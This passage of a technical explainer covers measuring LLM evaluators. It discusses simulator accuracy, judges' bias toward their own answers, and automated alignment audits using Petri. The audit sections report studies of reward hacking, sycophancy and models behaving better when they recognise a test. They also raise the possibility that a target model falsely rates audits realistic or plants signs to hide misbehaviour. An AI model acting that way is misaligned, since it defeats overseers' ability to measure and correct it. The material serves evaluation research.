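For the lamp, a verification question might be whether looking up order 1042 and then cancelling it would satisfy the customer. The question supplies the actions, so a wrong answer can't come from failing to think of the right actions. If a model does well on verification but badly on planning, the tester knows to look at the actions it proposes, or at how it combines those proposals with its predictions.

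### When average accuracy misleads

An average over many predictions depends on which predictions the test includes. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on EnvSimBench is 42.0%, because a quarter of the examples change nothing and three quarters change something. If 90% of the actions were simple look-ups, the same model with the same abilities would score

$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 22.7\% \approx 92\%$$

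and it would still get most cancellations and refunds wrong.

A model can also get a high score by predicting that little will happen. In Diplomacy, Qwen3-8B scored 84.3 out of 100 on a unit-by-unit comparison when given only the agent's orders. A forecast that no unit would move scored 81.5.

The replay results show the same thing. Li and colleagues' world model predicted 79% of observations exactly in WebShop and 71% in TextWorld, but its consistency ratio was 0.67 in WebShop and 0.92 in TextWorld. This is partly because exact matching counts different wording in TextWorld as an error even when the meaning is correct. In WebShop, wrong search results can lead the agent to a product that the real shop doesn't offer.

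Suppose one simulator of the lamp shop gets 95 of 100 predictions right, but all five errors concern whether the shop will cancel an order. Another gets 80 right, and its 20 errors concern the wording of confirmation messages. The second is less accurate but far more useful for testing an agent that handles cancellations. Yang and colleagues found that performance depends mainly on a few key steps, and that the total number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a task is. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) likewise argues that a textual world model must preserve the consequences that matter for action. This fits the ALFWorld results, where correctly predicting whether an action could be executed was more closely tied to good choices than correctly listing objects.

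Where the real outcomes are available, testers can measure the cost of the errors directly. They let an agent choose once with the simulator's predictions and once with the true outcomes, then calculate

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left[ V(a_t^{\text{true}}) - V(a_t^{\text{pred}}) \right]$$

where $V$ is the real value of an action, $a_t^{\text{true}}$ is the choice made with the true outcomes at decision $t$, and $a_t^{\text{pred}}$ is the choice made with the predictions. A wrong prediction that doesn't change the choice adds nothing to this loss. If the agent chooses wrongly even with true outcomes, the result also reflects its own weaknesses, so testers should repeat the comparison with more than one agent.

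## Measuring a judge's bias toward its own output

A judge that gives its own replies high marks may be favouring them, or the replies may simply be good.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that leading models could recognise their own texts and preferred them. Training that strengthened this recognition also strengthened the preference, as *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In *Beyond the Surface*, however, Alibaba's QwQ-32B chose its own answers over those of a Llama model in 93.0% of comparisons. Three outside models made the same choice 92.4% of the time, so the quality of QwQ-32B's answers explains almost all of its apparent bias.

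The usual measure of this bias, the score a judge gives its own answers minus the score it gives others' answers, can reflect little besides the quality of the judge's own answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four model families judge their own and one another's answers. The raw differences correlated at 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers. Qwen, the strongest, seemed heavily biased, and Yi, the weakest, seemed almost neutral.

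### An invented set of grades

Suppose model A judges written replies to 100 customers of the lamp shop. A, model B and a third model have each replied to every customer, and the third model's reply serves as the reference. The judge compares A's reply with the reference, then B's reply with the reference, without being told who wrote them. In each comparison, its *vote* is the probability it assigns to A's or B's reply being better than the reference. People who know the shop have decided which replies really are better.

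| Author | Replies better than the reference | Judge's average vote for them | Replies worse than the reference | Judge's average vote for them | Average vote overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the judge) | 80 | 80% | 20 | 50% | 74% |
| B | 40 | 80% | 60 | 40% | 56% |

The raw difference is 74 − 56 = 18 points. Part of it must reflect quality, because A beats the reference twice as often as B does.

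### Subtracting an outside verdict

*Beyond the Surface* replaces the comparison between models with a comparison between judges. Let $\delta$ be the real difference in quality between the judge's own answer and its rival, $b$ the judge's bias, and $\sigma$ the function that turns a difference into a probability. The DBG score (difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)]$$

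In practice, this is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from *gold judgments*, which are treated as the truth. In the shop, it is 74 − 80 = −6 points, so A appears to be biased against itself.

The gold judgments in the paper came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges under test were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The data were 500 examples each of general instructions, translation and factual questions. On the general instructions, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that larger judges are less biased.

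The method needs trustworthy gold judgments. In a check on 100 examples, the gold panel and human annotators gave one model similar win rates, 66% and 63%, but agreed on only 74 of the examples.

Even with perfect gold judgments, the score mixes bias with inaccuracy. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) show this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by splitting the difference into credit the judge's answers did not earn and merit the judge failed to recognise. For the shop,

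$$-6 = \underbrace{0.2 \times 50}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{0.8 \times 20}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Conversely, a judge that picks winners by coin flip can get a high DBG score without favouring its own model. If that model deserves to win 8% of the time, the judge still picks it 50% of the time, so the score is 42 points.

### Allowing for differences between judges

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once. Judge $j$ gives model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ a score on quality dimension $d$, such as completeness:

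$$\tilde{S}_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own}_{mj} + \lambda_{F(j)} \cdot \text{family}_{mj} + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

Here $S_{idm}$ is a human score for the same answer. The term $\delta_j$ allows for a judge that is lenient with everyone, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow human ones. Self-bias is $\gamma_j$, which applies only if the judge wrote the answer. Family bias is $\lambda_{F(j)}$, which applies if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. The remaining terms are an overall constant, a constant for each dimension and an error.

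With one judge and one dimension, the shop's data need only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The best fit gives $\beta = 36$, meaning that beating the reference raises the vote by 36 points. A beats the reference 40 percentage points more often than B, so

$$\gamma = 18 - 36 \times 0.4 = 3.6 \text{ points}$$

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three people rate each answer on up to six dimensions, and used the same nine models as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0,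 but they were about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

This method needs scores from humans or unrelated models for both the judge's own answers and others' answers. If those scores are noisy, the regression underestimates $\beta$ and counts some real quality as bias. In the shop example, an estimated slope of 26 instead of 36 would raise $\gamma$ from 3.6 to 7.6. The method also assumes that the judge and people otherwise have the same preferences. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and its own model writes long ones, the regression can count that preference for length as self-bias. Adding a control for length hardly changed the results in this study.

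### Comparing one inferior answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to grade it, and may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore find a *proxy*, another model $K$ whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference, and calculate

$$T = \mathbb{E}\left[s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)\right]$$

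where $s_J(o_J, o_R)$ is judge $J$'s vote for its own answer over the reference, and $s_J(o_K, o_R)$ is its vote for the proxy's answer over the same reference. Suppose B also loses to the reference for the 20 customers where A does, and the judge's average vote for B's replies there is 40%. Then $T$ is 50 − 40 = 10 points.

They repeated four earlier studies with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, covering mathematics, code, translation, summaries and other tasks. On average, about 10% of the apparent bias remained after this correction, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows results for some individual judges. The first column of figures is each judge's average vote for its own inferior answers, and the second subtracts its vote for the proxies' inferior answers.

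| Judge and task | Own inferior answers | Excess over proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, general instructions | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The share of bias that is real varies between judges, so the 10% does not apply to each one. On the mathematics problems, the average reduction of 99% combines judges whose bias ended below zero with Qwen2.5-72B, whose bias fell from 54.1 points to 20.0.

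The first two rows also reverse the earlier conclusion about size. The smallest Qwen model had a DBG score of 41.7 against the same rival on the same kind of task, but like the coin-flipping judge, it votes for inferior answers about half the time, no matter who wrote them. The 14-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of only 2.1, yet it favours its own inferior answers by 9.2 points.

This correction needs a comparable proxy and enough questions on which the judge's own model did badly. Strong models do badly on few questions, so the result for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics rests on only 20 problems. The proxy's answer may also be wrong in a different or more obvious way, and a judge that believes a false answer will both write it and vote for it, whoever wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only proxies that gave the same wrong answer, the results were similar but less precise. On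 open-ended tasks, other language models decide which answers are inferior, so their errors affect the corrected result.

### Why the corrections disagree

The shop's grades give a self-bias of 18, −6, 3.6 or 10 points, depending on the method. All four figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The DBG score compares A's total with the total it deserves, and it is −6 because the judge overlooks many of A's good replies. The proxy comparison measures how much better the judge treats A's inferior replies than B's, which is 10 points. The regression assumes that favouritism is the same for every reply, so it gives 3.6 by averaging the 10 points on inferior replies with the zero on good ones.

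Readers of the results may care most about how self-bias affects the final score. If the judge treated A's 20 inferior replies as it treats B's, A's score would fall from 74 to 72, so self-bias adds only 2 points. The judge's general inaccuracy has a larger effect. It shrinks the gap between A and B from the correct 40 points to 16, and self-bias then widens it to 18. Removing only the self-bias would return the gap to 16, so the tester would still have a poor judge.

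### Changing the judge and keeping the answer

With several judges, testers can estimate bias without gold judgments by comparing how different judges rate the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. For each answer, they calculated

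$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, $D$ is 2. The average $D$ was 1.22 places, and all eight models showed a bias toward their own answers. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average slightly, by 0.09 places, so the bias does not seem to depend on the judge having that information. In simulated consultations, where a Mistral model outside the comparison played every patient, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

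This is good evidence that self-preference persists in current models, but it doesn't show how much of that preference is error. If the best model is also the most accurate judge, it will rightly rank its own answers higher than less accurate judges do. A weak model that ranks almost at random will place its own poor answers near the middle, which also looks like favouritism.

Awuni and colleagues apply the same idea to model families. They compare different judges' support for the same family, which cancels out that family's strength, as in a crossed test of simulators. After this correction, Qwen's apparent bias fell from 16.0 to 7.6 points, and Yi's rose from about zero to 7.6. The average over the four families was 6.7 points, although no judge graded its own answers. Controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect.

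Familiarity may partly explain the bias. Judges predicted text from their own model family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This evidence is correlational, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the mechanism behind any remaining bias as still contested.

Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, and kept pairs with nearly equal scores. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in equally scored pairs written by other models. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method depends on the paired answers being equally good. If the two scoring models overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to choose the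 others, and its negative result is not evidence of bias against itself.

### Judges from other families, and panels

The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to any contestant. If every suitable judge is related to a contestant, a panel spreads the bias but doesn't remove it. For example, if each of three judges gives its own family 6 extra points, each of those families gains 2 points in the panel's average, and a contestant with no relative on the panel gains nothing. As with matched simulators, testers can exclude related judges from each contestant's average and correct for differences in the judges' leniency.

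In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. The judges also chose a different winner in 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, so testers should present every pair in both orders.

Neither step helps with a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the average steadier but would not reduce the bias.

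### Stable rankings with different scores

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) tested agents that use images and more than 500 software tools to carry out tasks for a simulated user. Three judges from different companies graded the same runs with the same instructions. Their rankings of the agents were almost identical, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99, but their pass rates differed. The table shows the pass rates in percent for four of the agents and for 100 runs that people also graded.

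| Runs | Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges | Gemini 3.0 Flash judges | Qwen3.5-397B judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8 | 53.5 | 58.5 | – |
| Kimi 2.6 | 41.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 47.3 | – |
| 100 runs graded by people | 34 | 46 | 51 | 44 |

The judges agree that Claude 4.5 Opus is the best agent, but disagree about whether it completes more than half of its tasks. A fourth judge, GPT-5.4, passed only 28 of the 100 runs that people graded.

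High rank correlations can also hide a judge's bias toward models from its own family. The Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. This brought Qwen3.5-27B level with GPT-5.4, which led it by about 7 points under the other two judges. The Qwen judge still agreed with people on 87 of the 100 runs, slightly more than any other judge, so high overall agreement with people doesn't rule out family bias. Claude 4.5 Opus also gained 5 points under the Qwen judge, so not every gain of this size comes from family bias.

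Human grades can help correct a score's level. If a judge wrongly passes a share $f$ of failed runs and wrongly fails a share $g$ of successful ones, then

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{judged pass rate} - f}{1 - f - g}$$

For the Claude judge, $f$ is 3.6% and $g$ is 27.3%, and correcting for these errors raises Claude 4.5 Opus's score from 48.8% to about 65%. The same correction gives 55% with the Gemini judge and 54% with the Qwen judge. The corrected scores still differ because 100 runs give only rough estimates of the error rates, and a judge's errors may vary between agents. Testers who need an absolute score should have people grade more runs, including enough from each agent.

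### Checking the recorded state

A check of the final database, like the one in τ-bench, removes self-preference from that part of the grade, because the same database gets the same result whichever model wrote the transcript. The check doesn't measure whether the agent was polite or told the customer the truth.

Ma and colleagues report a state check alongside the judge's verdict. It gives partial credit for each changed record, but none if the agent altered a table it should have left alone. GPT-5.4 had the best average on this check, 0.865 compared with 0.848 for Claude 4.5 Opus, but the judge passed it less often. Among GPT-5.4's runs that scored at least 0.8, the judge failed 52%, mostly for details such as a misread name or an unrequested action. A stricter state check could catch some of these. Testers can use such disagreements to choose which runs a person should read.

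Their judge also receives the tool calls, the results and the images, and is told to trust the tools' output over the agent's claims. It should therefore fail an agent that only claims to have cancelled an order. The instruction is sound here because the tools are ordinary code.

### What the judge cannot see

If a language model writes the tools' output, the same instruction makes the judge accept the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated shop cancels the kettle order after it has shipped, the transcript shows a request, a correct-looking command and a success message, but contains no evidence of the error for a judge that reads only this record. A check of the final state also passes the run if the simulator wrote that state. A judge from another model family would lack the same information.

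Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much such gaps reduce a judge's accuracy in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, though on written answers instead of simulated shops. In one example, an assistant said it could not estimate the cost of adding a second floor to a house from the passages it had retrieved. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to the price range in one of them. Across three judges and a larger set of examples, balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, was 57–59% without the source material and 78–80% with it. Even the cheapest judge did better with the source material than the most expensive judge did without it, despite a price difference of at least ten times.

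The judge in the shop therefore needs the cancellation rules and the original list of orders. It may not need the whole manual. In one of these tests, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. With the rules, the judge could detect that the kettle should not have been cancellable. But only a replay would reveal a difference between the written rules and the real order system.

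## Assigning the roles in automated alignment audits

An *alignment audit* looks for misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automating such audits, in October 2025. In Petri, one language model writes the test, plays the user and simulates the software, while another grades the result.

### How Petri works

The tester writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to investigate. For the lamp shop, it might ask whether the agent ever tells customers that it has done something it hasn't. Three models then take over:

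- The *auditor* invents the shop, writes the agent's instructions, plays the customer and makes up the result of every tool call.
- The *target* is the tested agent. It receives only the instructions, messages and tools that the auditor provides.
- The *judge* reads the finished transcript and rates it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy or deception.

After each reply from the target, the auditor decides what happens next. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and continue differently. Only the auditor then has a record of the abandoned branch.

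The auditor therefore has more influence on the score than the simulators in earlier sections, which responded to tasks that someone had already written. Two targets tested with the same seed may face different shops, customers and numbers of attempts. The judge also rates the audit itself, for example whether the auditor set up a valid scenario, and Meridian Labs advises checking those ratings before trusting its ratings of the target.

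Petri's first release included results for 14 models on 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds and a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite. Anthropic ran every target with two auditors and had three judges score each transcript, which makes the averages less dependent on any one model. Some roles still overlapped, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both judges and targets, and using a panel reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic also warns that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because their level depends on how many seeds give a target the chance to misbehave.

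Petri 3.0 split the auditor and the target into separate components that users can change independently, and Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls it (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Users now name a model for each of the three roles (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*), so they can avoid using one model for several roles, but they still have to choose the models with care. An add-on called Dish takes the target's instructions and tools from real agent software, so the auditor doesn't have to invent that part of the simulation (Meridian Labs, *How Dish Differs from Petri*).

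### Why a score belongs to a combination of models

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much Petri's results depend on the setup. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. Each audit tested a coding agent for one of three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, endorsing a faulty code change under pressure (sycophancy), or making a project's checks pass without doing the work (reward hacking).

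The auditor worked with no extra material, with a real codebase, or with transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. Slater and colleagues planned 20 audits for each combination and averaged the scores of three judges, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. None of the judges comes from the same family as an auditor or a target. These are the average reward-hacking scores, where 1 is the lowest possible:

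| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's scores as a target range from 1.3 to 9.1, although the model and the behaviour under test are the same throughout. A report that "Grok 4.5 scores 4.8 for reward hacking" would therefore be incomplete without naming the auditor, its materials and the judges.

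Slater and colleagues analysed the scores with an ordinal model, which uses their order without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 8 to 9. For resource $r$ and auditor-target pair $p$,

$$P(Y \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - \eta_{r,p}), \qquad \eta_{r,p} = \beta_r + \gamma_p + \delta_{r,p}$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $\theta_k$ marks the boundary above the $k$-th score level, and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. $\beta_r$ is the effect of the resource, $\gamma_p$ is the effect of the auditor-target pair, and $\delta_{r,p}$ lets the resource's effect vary between pairs. Each pair counts as one unit because the auditor and target create the conversation together.

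In the model without the last term, the codebase multiplies the odds of a higher reward-hacking score by an estimated 0.28, and the transcripts multiply them by an estimated 24.7. These are averages, and the effects differed between pairs. The codebase greatly lowered the scores when Grok was the auditor but hardly changed them when GPT-5.6 was. However, the GPT-5.6 scores were already close to 1 and could barely fall.

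The sycophancy scores give clearer evidence that the pairing of auditor and target matters, because they had room to rise or fall. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. Averaged over all pairs, the codebase had no significant effect on sycophancy.

The auditor received a summary of the benchmark along with the transcripts. To check whether the increase came from the transcripts' information about the target, Slater and colleagues ran the audits again with only the summary as a control. This reproduced most of the increase. The transcripts added a little, mainly when Grok was the target.

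A later test used different reward-hacking scenarios, which Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) wrote for *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. With these scenarios, the transcripts no longer had an effect, but a library of real codebases and other materials lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. When the same three judges graded the same audits with a yes-or-no question instead of a 10-point scale, neither effect was significant. The conclusion therefore depends on the grading instructions as well as the models.

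A lower score also has two possible explanations. The codebase may have made the scenario more realistic, so the target behaved better, or it may have led the auditor to a scenario that tested the behaviour less well. The judges rated realism higher in the two pairs where reward hacking fell most, which fits the first explanation, but they agreed only weakly with one another about realism. Anthropic had the same problem with Petri 2.0. After Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, some targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunity.

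### Why the Grok pair cannot show a self-advantage

Grok auditing Grok is the only same-model pair in the study. Slater and colleagues didn't use GPT-5.6 as a target because they expected high costs and many refusals.

Without extra material, DeepSeek's sycophancy score is 2.4 points higher than Grok's when GPT-5.6 is the auditor and 5.1 points higher when Grok is. Relative to DeepSeek, Grok therefore looks about 2.7 points better on sycophancy when it audits itself, and 0.9 points worse on reward hacking. Based on the reported intervals, the standard error of each of these two changes is about 0.9 points, so only the sycophancy result is clearly different from zero.

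Under the self-advantage formula for crossed tests, the 2.7 points would be attributed to Grok's double role, but Grok might just be especially effective at auditing DeepSeek, or GPT-5.6 at auditing Grok. Three unmatched pairs are too few to rule this out. Harmful compliance can't be compared at all, because GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor in two of the three conditions.

An auditor might find more misbehaviour in its own model because it is better at predicting that model's weaknesses, or less because it shares the same blind spots. To measure this effect, testers would need GPT-5.6 as a target, DeepSeek as an auditor, and some auditors unrelated to any target.

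### Using the target to judge realism

Researchers deliberately give the target one role, that of distinguishing audits from real use. This matters because a model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would in real use. Counting how often the target mentions a test isn't enough, since it may notice without saying so.

Kissane and colleagues instead use the *realism win rate*, building on earlier work. A judge receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ranks them by realism:

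$$\text{realism win rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the judge ranks an audit above 5 of 25 real transcripts, the rate is 20%. A judge that can't tell audits from real transcripts would produce a rate of about 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and realism judge in ten audits for each of five reward-hacking scenarios. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target's cheating rate didn't change significantly, though it did in most of the pairs that Slater and colleagues tested with the same scenarios.

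Using the target as the judge makes sense here because the researchers want to measure the target's own suspicion. Another model could miss clues that the target notices or count clues that the target misses. Models also differ in what makes them suspicious. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake conversations with harmful requests for tests, while Gemini 3 Pro did so less. The researchers also know which transcript came from an audit, so they can check the judge's answers, which they could not do in the same way for a judge of quality.

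A judge may still recognise its own replies in a transcript and react to those. To test this, Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 judge audits of both models. The judges differed greatly in how well they detected audits, but the choice of target made little difference. This is reassuring, though the test used one scenario and ten audits per target.

### When the target also shapes the audit

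Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, gave the target more influence. Before the auditor sends a message or a tool result, a copy of the target criticises its realism, the auditor revises it, and another copy chooses the more realistic version. The target model then also judges the finished audit. These are the realism win rates on up to 149 seeds, with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor throughout:

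| Target and realism judge | Standard Petri | With the target's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Using the target for both feedback and the final judgment could inflate the result here. If the target prefers some irrelevant style, its feedback will push the audit toward that style, and its final judgment will reward it. This is the same problem as selecting for a predictor's errors, except that the errors are about realism rather than success.

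Ahlqvist and colleagues checked for this in 24 coding scenarios by having GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judge the audits of GPT-5.5. Feedback and Dish each still improved on standard Petri, and using both gave the highest rate in every comparison. The rates changed with the judge, as did which of the two methods ranked higher. The check supports the claim that realism improved, but not the size of the improvement, and it covers only two of the targets.

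Human ratings support this result. A researcher rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how openly the target voiced suspicion in 65 transcripts that at least one model judge had flagged. Ratings were 0.33 lower with feedback, counting unflagged transcripts as free of suspicion.

### What the target's judgment cannot show

Opus 4.8 may be better than Sonnet 4.6 at recognising an audit, so the rates in the table don't show that Sonnet's audits were more realistic. To compare audits of different targets, testers need to use the same judge throughout.

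If the target also provides feedback, changing the target changes the test. Audits of GPT-5.5 strayed much further from their seed instructions than audits of the other targets. To find out why, Ahlqvist and colleagues took ten seeds and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time: the target, the model that chooses between versions, and the critic. Only replacing the critic brought the audits back to their instructions. GPT-5.5 took the seed's specific purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus.

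Feedback raised concerning-behaviour scores for the other three targets but lowered them for GPT-5.5. Part of that drop could have come from audits that no longer tested the behaviour. However, the drop was almost the same in audits that followed their seeds closely, so GPT-5.5's own behaviour probably explains most of it.

Realism win rates also don't place audits on a single scale. In recreations of ordinary coding tasks with Opus 4.7 as target and judge, audits with Dish beat the real transcript in 13.6% of comparisons, and standard audits beat it in 15.8%. Yet when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it preferred the Dish audits 59.2% of the time. The effect of Dish also depended on the auditor, with the win rate rising from 9% to 16% for GPT-5.4 and falling from 22% to 13% for Opus 4.7.

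The method also relies on the target to judge honestly. To hide its misbehaviour, a model could falsely rate audits as convincing, or use its feedback to leave recognisable signs in them. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no indication of this but didn't investigate it. Even if the target judged honestly, a result of 50% would show only that it couldn't distinguish the transcripts in that comparison, not that it would behave the same way in real use.

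The argument for using the target as the realism judge doesn't apply to grading its misbehaviour, because testers aren't trying to measure the target's opinion of its own conduct. Ahlqvist and colleagues averaged the grades of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was a target, although both come from the same families as some of the targets. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether Sonnet 4.5 had cheated. If it missed its own cheating equally often with and without real resources, their comparison would still show the direction of any change, but the measured cheating rates would be too low.
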